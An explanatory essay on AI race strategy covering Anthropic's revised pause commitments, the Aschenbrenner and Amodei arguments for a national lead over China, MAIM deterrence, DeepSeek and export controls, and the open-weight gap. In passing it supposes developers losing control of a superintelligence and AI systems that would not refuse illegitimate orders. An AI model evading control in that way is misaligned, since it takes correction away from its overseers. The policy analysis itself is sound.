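The promises about pausing in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, came to depend on the company's rivals. In the original version, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it also refused to use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, and would not count them as part of the existing danger when it measured how much risk a model added.

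Anthropic qualified this commitment in October 2024. In a footnote quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, it reserved the option of lowering its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It kept the main commitment in the May 2025 version of the policy, still promising to pause the training of any model at least as capable as one that required stronger security, until that security was in place.

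Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026. The new policy separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Scott Alexander had used much the same reasoning in 2015 to argue that OpenAI should not publish its work. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation its policy described had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

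An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay for safety. It applies to "highly capable" models. Roughly, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research has doubled the overall pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
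| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor with weak precautions is level or close behind | No promise to delay |

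Anthropic's policy includes a safety margin in the form of a promise that applies while the company is ahead. The promise expires when the lead does, whether or not the safety work is finished. If Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to make its safety case, it can proceed with at least two months of work undone. The policy does not define a "significant" lead, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has one.

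The last row is the case that worried Karnofsky. It is also where the 2013 race model predicts the least caution, because in that model a leader takes less care as its lead shrinks. Anthropic has not ruled out pausing in that case. It clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic 2026), and its current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Neither statement commits Anthropic to pausing, so outsiders cannot hold it to doing so.

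In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified its test for a doubling of AI progress. The test would not be met if automated research sped progress up dramatically but other factors slowed it down by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company could therefore depend heavily on automated research before any of these promises to delay took effect, unless its models could also replace its research staff.

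People disagreed about how much the February rewrite had changed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, described the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, responded to expected criticism by saying that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A LessWrong commenter on the post replied that the policy had been presented as unconditional, and that Anthropic employees had never described it as depending on what other companies did.

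The 2024 footnote supports the insider's claim that the exception predated the rewrite. But an exception makes a different impression when a company organises its promises around it than when it appears in a footnote. An Anthropic executive defended the change by asking whether it made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

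Anthropic's safeguards against acting on this reasoning too readily are mostly internal. If the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that others already impose similar risks, it must disclose how its models and precautions compare with its competitors'. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must then approve the decision. In 2023 Anthropic had refused to consider other companies' models when judging its own, but it now allows the comparison under these conditions.

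### Three premises and their objections

If someone will build very powerful AI anyway, the case for a careful company in front needs three further premises.

1. The company can gain a lead long enough for useful safety work.
2. It will spend that lead on safety when it matters.
3. Its presence at the front improves its rivals' safety by more than it speeds them up.

Leads may be too short for the necessary safety work. Greenblatt estimated that a leading company relying on its own lead would have two to nine months, and Lifland now expects a close race. Some safety tests already take longer than the time between models. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people do dangerous biological work, but such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The trial's results were also ambiguous. A short lead can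 still leave time for precautions that take weeks, so this objection is strongest if alignment is hard.

A company might also keep its lead instead of slowing down. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the common view that AI developers all wish they could slow down and race only because the others do. If he is right, a longer lead will not make most of them more careful, because pressure from rivals is not what keeps them from slowing down. The second premise then depends on finding an unusual company that would use its lead to be more careful, and on that company remaining willing to do so as it gains investors and income.

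Anthropic provided a small test of this idea on 30 November 2026, when it announced a six-week delay to its next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the delay was meant to strengthen the company's safeguards, and that Amodei might extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described it as a delay in training. That would give up more of a lead than postponing a release, because a company can keep using an unreleased model in its own research.

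The decision is evidence that a company near the front will sometimes wait without being legally required to. But the six-week delay was well short of the several months that the ai2040 roadmap recommends for a responsible leader, and it did not obviously hurt Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. A harder test would be a delay that made the company lose its position.

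Amodei conceded most on the third premise. A leading company speeds up others by showing what is possible and by attracting investment to the field. Several of Anthropic's founders had done this before starting the company, by working out how predictably AI improves with more data and computing power and by leading the training of OpenAI's GPT-3. If a careful company gains a six-month margin but brings powerful AI forward by a year for everyone, the world has less time than it would have had without the company. That loss is worthwhile only if the research the company can do at the frontier is much better than what people could have done in the lost year.

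The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic's approach leads other companies to join both the race toward better practices and the race toward superintelligence. Mowshowitz believes that even the best current practices are inadequate, which would make this a poor exchange. He also pointed to Amodei's footnote, because a company that can raise standards from second place, or from a tie for first, has less reason to push the frontier forward. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but that is a reason for a democratic country to lead, whichever of its companies is in front.

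## A national lead as a condition of safety

If the main fear is that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first, which country leads matters more than which company does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He wanted the United States and its allies to keep a "healthy lead" over China, perhaps two years, so that they could slow down when AI became most dangerous without falling behind.

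Unlike a company, a government can make every developer on its territory follow the same rules. It can also lengthen its country's lead by holding rivals back, for example by blocking chip sales to them, whereas a company mostly has to move faster, which speeds up the whole field. But some of a country's rivals have nuclear weapons, and they may see its lead as a threat to their survival. Shulman and Armstrong weighed these dangers in 2011 and looked first to an agreement between states. Aschenbrenner thought an agreement could come only after one side had clearly won.

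### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Aschenbrenner expected AI to take over AI research around 2027 or 2028. He thought a leading company could then run roughly 100 million automated researchers, which would make ten years of algorithmic progress in one. AI would go from human level to far beyond it in about a year, though it might take a few months or a few years. This forecast is on the border between a fast and a slow takeoff.

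Aschenbrenner reckoned that a million times more research effort would speed up progress only about tenfold, because automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments. His friend James Bradbury doubted even that, arguing that tens of thousands of academics contribute little to frontier AI because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner answered that most academics had not been working on large language models and did not know how companies train them. He also expected automated researchers to waste fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could cut the computing power most projects needed by a factor of three to ten.

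A shortage of chips could also make the takeoff harder to manage. A company might do only one or two very large training runs in that year, each combining many improvements found in small tests. Models would then improve in big steps even though the research was continuous, so developers would have fewer intermediate versions on which to try their safety methods.

Aschenbrenner was optimistic about alignment as a technical problem but afraid of how people would handle it. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues had used a small model to supervise a larger one, and found that this worked across part of the gap in intelligence between them. He thought fairly simple methods had a good chance of aligning systems somewhat smarter than people, which could then do the alignment research for their successors. But he expected years of AI progress to pass in months, and thought test results might look acceptable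 while containing signs of trouble. He estimated that perhaps a few dozen people were working seriously on the problem, and complained that no company had shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety.

If these beliefs are right, a lead is very valuable, because careful work would probably succeed and haste could ruin it. One of his examples of care was a six-month delay in the middle of the takeoff. A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country with a two-month lead would lose its lead if it waited that long.

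Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for military reasons. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten years of progress a year, a lead of two or three years would match the gap in the Gulf War, and he thought it would be enough to disable an opponent's nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo had made a similar comparison in 2019 and then noticed that a lead in calendar time tends to shrink if rivals share in the acceleration, a problem Aschenbrenner proposed to address through secrecy.

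He thought American companies were so badly protected that China could easily steal the algorithms for AGI, or the finished system. China could already make chips that cost only two or three times as much for the same performance, and in ten years it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States had in total. If it stole the software as well, it might overtake a more cautious United States.

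He considered a safety treaty fanciful while the race was close, because if a few months' lead in AI was decisive, a country that cheated could win the race. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating. He therefore proposed offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

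### Amodei's alliance of democracies

In October 2024 Dario Amodei proposed a similar leader in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. A coalition of democracies would secure a clear advantage in powerful AI, use it to achieve "robust military superiority", and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", making permanent the moment when the Cold War ended and democracy seemed to have won. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* interpreted the proposal as one that might secure the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. Amodei presented the coalition as a way to protect democracy rather than to gain time for alignment.

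He brought the two aims together in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he repeated that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. He worried that the leader's advantage could keep growing, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, and he wanted to prevent any authoritarian country from entering this loop first. A balance of power would not reassure him, because several countries with equally strong AI might deter one another, but each government could still use its AI to repress its own people.

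Amodei thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he thought democracies could slow it slightly if they refused to sell China chips and chipmaking machines. This would hold China back for a few years, giving democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. He had already defended such controls in January 2025, after China's DeepSeek released a strong model. A lead gained through an embargo has an advantage over one gained by racing, because nobody has to push the frontier forward faster to get it.

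Amodei thought democracies could misuse the lead. He compared them to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He wanted them to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He warned that a government could record every conversation in public places, which might be legal in the United States, and use AI to work out each citizen's loyalties from the recordings. He also feared that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

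### Two reasons for wanting the same lead

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both argue that a national lead buys time for alignment and that it keeps power from authoritarian states. A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the other.

| | Time for alignment | Power over authoritarian states |
|---|---|---|
| What the leader does with its lead | Gives part of it up to work more carefully | Keeps it, or extends it |
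| If alignment is easy | The lead has little use | The lead is as valuable as ever |
| If alignment is very hard | The lead is too short | Winning is no use, because the winner loses control too |
| If China verifiably slows down | The United States can slow down too, even without a lead | The United States still wants to be ahead |

Slowing down for safety work shortens a country's military lead. If the United States is 12 months ahead and its government insists on staying at least nine months ahead for military reasons, only three months are available for safety. People will agree to give up less of the lead when they find the rival more frightening.

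The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, relied on the second claim. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation does not mention holding part of the lead in reserve for safety. It also went further than American policy at the time. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) pointed out a month later that most politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

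The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is closer to that general aim. It called for American dominance in AI on economic and military grounds, and for exporting American chips and models so that other countries would depend on them. It also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems. But it did not suggest giving up any of the lead to allow time for that research, so someone who thought alignment was easy could support the whole plan.

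Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) uses both claims, though not equally. It describes two futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies release in 2028. In the other, China is only a few months behind and uses AI more quickly in its economy and armed forces. *2028* estimates that the American lead at the time was "at least several months" but acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain.

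Anthropic expected the larger lead to come mainly from chips. According to an analysis it cited, the total computing power of Huawei's chip output would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argued that Chinese developers had still stayed close by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and training their models on the answers of American models. If the United States closed these routes, it might lock in a lead of one to two years.

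Most of the paper is about power. Anthropic wanted democracies to set the rules for AI and to keep the Chinese Communist Party from using it for repression, hacking and war. Its safety argument is that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic noted that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year, and thought China would be more willing to discuss safety if it were far behind. But the paper does not propose that American developers slow down during any of the 12 to 24 months, and it recommends adopting AI faster at home. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in weakening its Chinese competitors.

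By Aschenbrenner's standard, the lead Anthropic wanted would be long enough for a six-month delay, but the lead it thought the United States had might not be. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic denied that the competition had a finish line after which one side would have won for good. If that is right, a country that falls behind can catch up later, so it is less dangerous to use up part of a lead, but winning is also less likely to settle anything.

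### Whether a race defeats its purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that anyone who believes superintelligence might give its first owner a decisive military advantage should be afraid to race for it. They did not dispute the belief itself.

Katzke and Futerman's first reason was the risk of war. If a superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before it was finished. They considered three ways the United States might avoid this.

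- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- China does not know how far the project has got. This is unlikely, because it could watch the construction, the electricity use and the researchers.
- China believes it may win. But then the race is close, and no safety margin is left.

This is a serious problem for the idea of a healthy lead, since a lead long enough for careful safety work also gives a rival the most reason to attack. China will keep up if it can steal the research, and it may turn to force if it cannot. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

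Aschenbrenner saw this danger himself. He wrote that the incentives for first strikes would at first be "tremendous", because a rival would have only a short time to act. He proposed offering China a deal before it became desperate. That requires China to believe that a country about to gain complete military superiority will keep its promise not to use it.

The second reason is loss of control. A leader gains a decisive advantage only if AI improves too quickly for others to catch up, which also leaves its developers the least time to learn how to control it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, objected to Amodei's alliance on similar grounds in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's geopolitical preferences, because whoever built such a system before solving alignment would lose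 control of it and the race would have no winner. Aschenbrenner could reply that a two-year lead makes alignment solvable. The disagreement is then about how hard alignment is, and it matters much less who China's leaders are.

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how fear of China can outweigh fear of AI. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will go ahead. If alignment turns out to be harder and the 10% rises to 30%, it should hold back. But if it also becomes 50% sure that China will build one, it should go ahead again, whereas a government that wanted the lead only for safety would still hold back.

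They then argued that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, so each would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these figures, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. Inspections would not have to be very good to provide that much confidence.

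The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If winning alone is worth 9, a country needs to be more than 50% confident. If it is worth more than 10, racing is better whatever the other country does, and detecting a breach helps only if somebody can still stop it. Katzke and Futerman chose a low value because they expected the winner to risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Somebody who shares Aschenbrenner's view of alignment and trusts the American government might choose a much higher value. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

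Katzke and Futerman expected an agreement on AI in general to fail, because armies and businesses use the same systems and inspectors would learn too many secrets. They were more hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres and no economy would depend on it yet. Their argument is less convincing if companies reach superintelligence by steadily improving the products they already sell, since inspectors would then have to tell a forbidden project from ordinary business in the same building. They conceded that their plan would be harder to carry out if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

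Another objection is that talk of an inevitable race helps to cause one. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Aschenbrenner presented a government project as a forecast, and wrote that he wished it were otherwise, but he also gave advice when he wrote that the United States "must win". If Chinese officials read that advice as American policy, they have a reason to speed up their own AI development.

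### Deterrence instead of a lead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposed relying on the threat of sabotage. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under what they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a state that sees a rival trying to build superintelligence can disrupt the project with spies, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombs. Each side knows this, so neither tries to build it. They contrasted this with seeking a monopoly on superintelligence and with a pivotal act.

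MAIM would make a large national lead much less valuable, because a country could not turn it into dominance without inviting an attack. It would also give both countries more time to work on alignment, because each would be afraid to go faster, and neither would need a lead to get that time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made nearly the same prediction as Aschenbrenner about how rivals would react, but gave opposite advice. Aschenbrenner wanted to make American projects as hard to attack as possible, while MAIM works only as long as projects stay vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes remain as a threat, and the situation becomes dangerously unstable. Better security would therefore protect a lead against theft but could make an attack on it more violent.

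Deterrence also requires each side to notice a dangerous project in time. Aschenbrenner expected most of the takeoff's progress to happen inside data centres over about a year, possibly a few months. A rival could see the buildings but might not know how capable the systems inside had become, so it might strike too late or attack a project that was no threat. Slower progress would give both sides more time to check.

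### One Western project or several

A country can be far ahead of its rivals while its own companies are nearly level with each other. Suppose China is 12 months behind the United States, but the three best American companies are within two months of one another. If one of them stops for six months to work on safety, the other two overtake it, so no company can use the country's lead for safety work without falling behind, even though that lead has not shrunk.

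Aschenbrenner expected the government to bring the leading laboratories together, and predicted that they would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his) into a national project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could protect its secrets from a major state, and that neither chief executives nor non-profit boards should control a weapon of this kind. A merger would also pool the laboratories' computing power. If three American companies each had twice as many chips as China's best developer, together they would have six times as many.

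In 2024, Forethought tentatively rejected merging AI projects into one. It was unsure that a merger would improve security, because a single project would also be a more attractive target. Katzke and Futerman likewise warned that concentrating the work would make it easier to destroy in one attack.

Forethought's main objection was to the concentration of power, and Katzke and Futerman strengthened that objection. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage over foreign armies, they argued, it also gives the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over everyone at home. Those people could carry out a coup much more easily than anyone can today, and a project that works fast and in secret gives courts and legislators little chance to object. The American checks and balances that Aschenbrenner hoped would restrain the project rely on many people being able to refuse an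 order, and AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials might not refuse. A merger that gives democracies the longest lead could therefore destroy democracy at home.

Amodei preferred to keep the companies separate and slow them all down by law. If every American developer had to pass the same tests before training a more powerful system, none would lose its place by waiting, and the country could give up part of its lead without handing the technology to one group. The government would have to write rules that work while AI is changing quickly, and Amodei acknowledged that American policymakers had rejected even modest ones. The 2026 proposals to slow down within the limits of the American lead face the same difficulty.

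## What DeepSeek's 2025 releases did to the argument for a US lead

People who want the United States to have a long lead over China assume that such a lead is possible. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, gave them reason to doubt this in December 2024 and January 2025, when it released two AI models that came close to the best American ones. It reported a very low training cost and let anyone download the models. The chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Some people took the releases as evidence that American limits on chip sales to China could not work, while Dario Amodei concluded that the limits mattered more than ever.

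### The models and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost that made headlines, $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This figure covers the final training of one model, most of which took less than two months on 2,048 chips. It leaves out earlier research and the trial runs DeepSeek used to choose the design and data. According to press reports that Amodei cited but could not confirm, DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion.

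R1, released on 20 January 2025, was V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version that learned without any worked examples from people. The model tried mathematics and programming problems, software checked the final answers, and training rewarded the correct ones. Its score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported in September 2025 that R1 had cost only $294,000 on top of the roughly $6 million for V3.

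The research firm SemiAnalysis gave V3 94.1 points and OpenAI's GPT-4o 95.5 on four benchmarks combined, but GPT-4o had come out seven months earlier. R1 was closer to the frontier. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed American model had first reached R1's level on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. R1 came out 130 days later.

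### Amodei's reply

In January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year.
2. DeepSeek trained V3 most of a year after Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a fourfold saving was normal.
3. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, by an amount that he equated with another factor of two.
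4. A cost about eight times lower was therefore on trend.

Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If it cost $40 million, an eighth of that would be $5 million, close to what DeepSeek reported.

Whether V3 was ahead of the trend depends on which model it is compared with. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 11 times as many chip hours to train, on better chips, and performed no better. Meta had released Llama 3.1 only five months earlier, and if efficiency improves fourfold a year, the expected saving over that time is less than twofold. Either V3 was well ahead of the trend or Llama was expensive for its date. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) found that standard formulas predict about 2.5 million chip hours for a model of V3's size and training data. That makes DeepSeek's figure believable, but the formulas do not cover how good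 the model should be for the money.

Amodei's argument for export controls did not depend on exactly how much DeepSeek had saved. He expected companies to put any savings into training better models. He thought AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would still need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, he foresaw a "bipolar" world in which China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, making the world "unipolar" at least for a time. He thought this temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI.

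He did not think DeepSeek's 50,000 chips showed that the controls had failed. By his account, many were types that Washington had not banned, or had banned only after DeepSeek probably bought them, and some were probably smuggled. A country can hide $1 billion of trade, but he doubted it could hide the $10 billion to $100 billion that a million or more chips would cost.

A temporary lead becomes durable only if takeoff is fast and most of the leader's gains stay secret. Otherwise, China gets the same abilities some months later.

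By Amodei's reasoning, DeepSeek's results could hardly have counted against chip export controls, because a weak Chinese model would have suggested that the controls were working and a strong one made them more urgent. His position was consistent, since his forecast concerned far larger collections of chips than DeepSeek had, but this meant that the forecast could only be properly tested later.

### Export controls and the fear of racing

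Amodei had warned about AI races for years when Schneider (2025) asked him in *ChinaTalk* how he had arrived at his view of export controls. Amodei replied that his concern about races and his view of export controls "aren't really opposed". He argued that if the United States and China were level at every stage, each would have good economic and military reasons to keep going, and nothing would stop them. He accepted the common objection to American safety laws, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone.

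Amodei thought export controls could ease the conflict between staying ahead and taking time for safety, because they lengthen a lead without requiring the leader to hurry. He said in ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making sure its own systems were safe, an example almost the same as Aschenbrenner's. He thought two years was the largest lead anyone could achieve, and that keeping China from stealing the best models for that long would be "quite challenging".

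He said nothing like domestic law existed between the two countries. He thought treaties might make things 10% safer, which was worth having, but that only very strong evidence of danger would persuade both governments to pause. He told people who wanted a pause that their first task should be to produce that evidence.

This answer assumes that alignment is moderately difficult, so that six months of extra work would make a real difference. It also assumes that export controls don't change the race itself, although Chinese officials might respond to them by investing more in AI and their own chips.

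### Other conclusions from the same event

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target, because better algorithms can partly replace chips. A stronger version of this view is that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient. Amodei denied this, saying that DeepSeek's resources had not been much more limited than those of American companies. DeepSeek's chief executive complicated the claim that controls had failed when he said that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

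People who expect algorithms to make up for missing chips assume that the decisive stage of AI development will depend more on ideas than on computing power. If takeoff instead consists of millions of automated researchers running experiments, a country with few chips will fall behind even if its ideas are equally good. The expected date of powerful AI matters too. When Schneider raised Nvidia's argument that refusing to sell chips to China creates customers for Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor, Amodei agreed that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years. But he called that period almost irrelevant, because he expected the critical years to end by 2030 at the latest. Nvidia's argument is much stronger for someone who expects powerful AI in the 2040s.

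A second conclusion was that the American lead was too short to leave time for safety work. This follows from Amodei's own figures, which put V3 level with American models 7 to 10 months older. A country that uses six months of a seven-month lead for safety work has one month left. As with a company's lead, this objection is strongest if alignment is hard, and weak if the leader's AI can do years of safety research in a few weeks.

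Others focused on the open release. Anyone can copy a downloadable, or "open-weight", model, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently. In June 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) applied this reasoning to hacking. By then Anthropic was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Uren thought downloadable models had advanced so far that restricting one company's model no longer made much difference. He interpreted a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as agreement that the ability would spread. In 2025, Amodei had called the availability of weights mostly a "red herring" because he was concerned with how powerful a Chinese company's model was.

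The two sides were worried about different leads. When DeepSeek publishes a model, everyone can use its work, including American companies. This shrinks the lead that both countries have over criminals and small states, but does not by itself help China catch up with the United States. Open release also weakens a leader much more in a slow takeoff, where many people hold models nearly as strong as the best, than in a fast takeoff inside one company, where outsiders get only older systems.

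Finally, some people rejected the race between the US and China. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objected that Amodei offered only a choice between American and Chinese domination, and suggested that Americans begin by keeping their own companies from militarising AI. If neither country can stay far ahead, an agreement looks more attractive to both. But an agreement requires a takeoff slow enough for negotiations and inspections, and it helps if both governments believe alignment is hard.

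### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek openly used the method on its own systems. It taught V3 some of the reasoning of an R1 model, and trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, after which they outperformed their original versions.

Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had also distilled OpenAI's models without permission. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, though V3 had trained on web pages that would have included some AI-written text. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the result suggested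 DeepSeek had not needed OpenAI's examples.

Distillation shortens a lead because the follower does not have to discover everything the leader discovered. But it can copy only what the leader lets people use. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and a rival needs two more months to collect the model's answers and train on them. The rival looks two months behind in public tests but is six months behind what the leader has internally. To get ahead, the rival needs its own methods, such as the trial and error that produced R1.

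Once a leader sells access to its best model, rivals can train their own models on its outputs. This gives the leader an unusual reason to delay releases. Delay protects its lead and allows more time for safety tests, but the company loses income. Amodei mentioned milder defences, such as hiding a model's reasoning from users and detecting customers who are distilling it, but compared the problem to cybersecurity, in which nobody wins permanently.

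### How far behind

Several groups have since measured the gap. The research organisation Epoch AI compares Chinese models with American ones, and open-weight models with closed ones, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Two other estimates cover only hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced one, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI published the other, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

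| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to late 2025 | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models and the frontier, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
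| Barry, October 2026 | The same, on a different set of tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model and public closed models | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the gap is measured. In its May estimate, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher widened the gap from four months to six. The average difference was 8 points on Epoch's index, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. The six-month figure seems closer to what most people mean by being behind.

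The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* put it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI suggested that developers of open models may tune them harder for public tests.

Even for one model on one index, the size of the gap depends on the date chosen. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December nothing better had replaced it, so the gap was 93 days. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes using the model as a paid service on 23 October, when by the same reckoning it was only 52 days behind. Some open-weight models are American, and the best of these was about six months behind in December.

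All these estimates leave out unreleased models. If American companies are further ahead in private than in public, their lead is longer than any of the estimates, and this hidden lead matters most in a takeoff driven by automated research.

### The arguments after two years

In January 2025 Amodei thought that several companies could make good reasoning models only because this kind of training was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". It was still true in December 2026, at least on general benchmarks, where the best Chinese model was no further behind than R1 had been. This is evidence against the simplest argument for chip controls, that a shortage of chips would soon keep Chinese models far from the frontier.

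A shortage of chips may still limit how much a company can do with a good model. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A country short of chips might match its rival's best model and still be unable to run nearly as many automated researchers. Nobody can observe how close Chinese companies would have come without the export controls.

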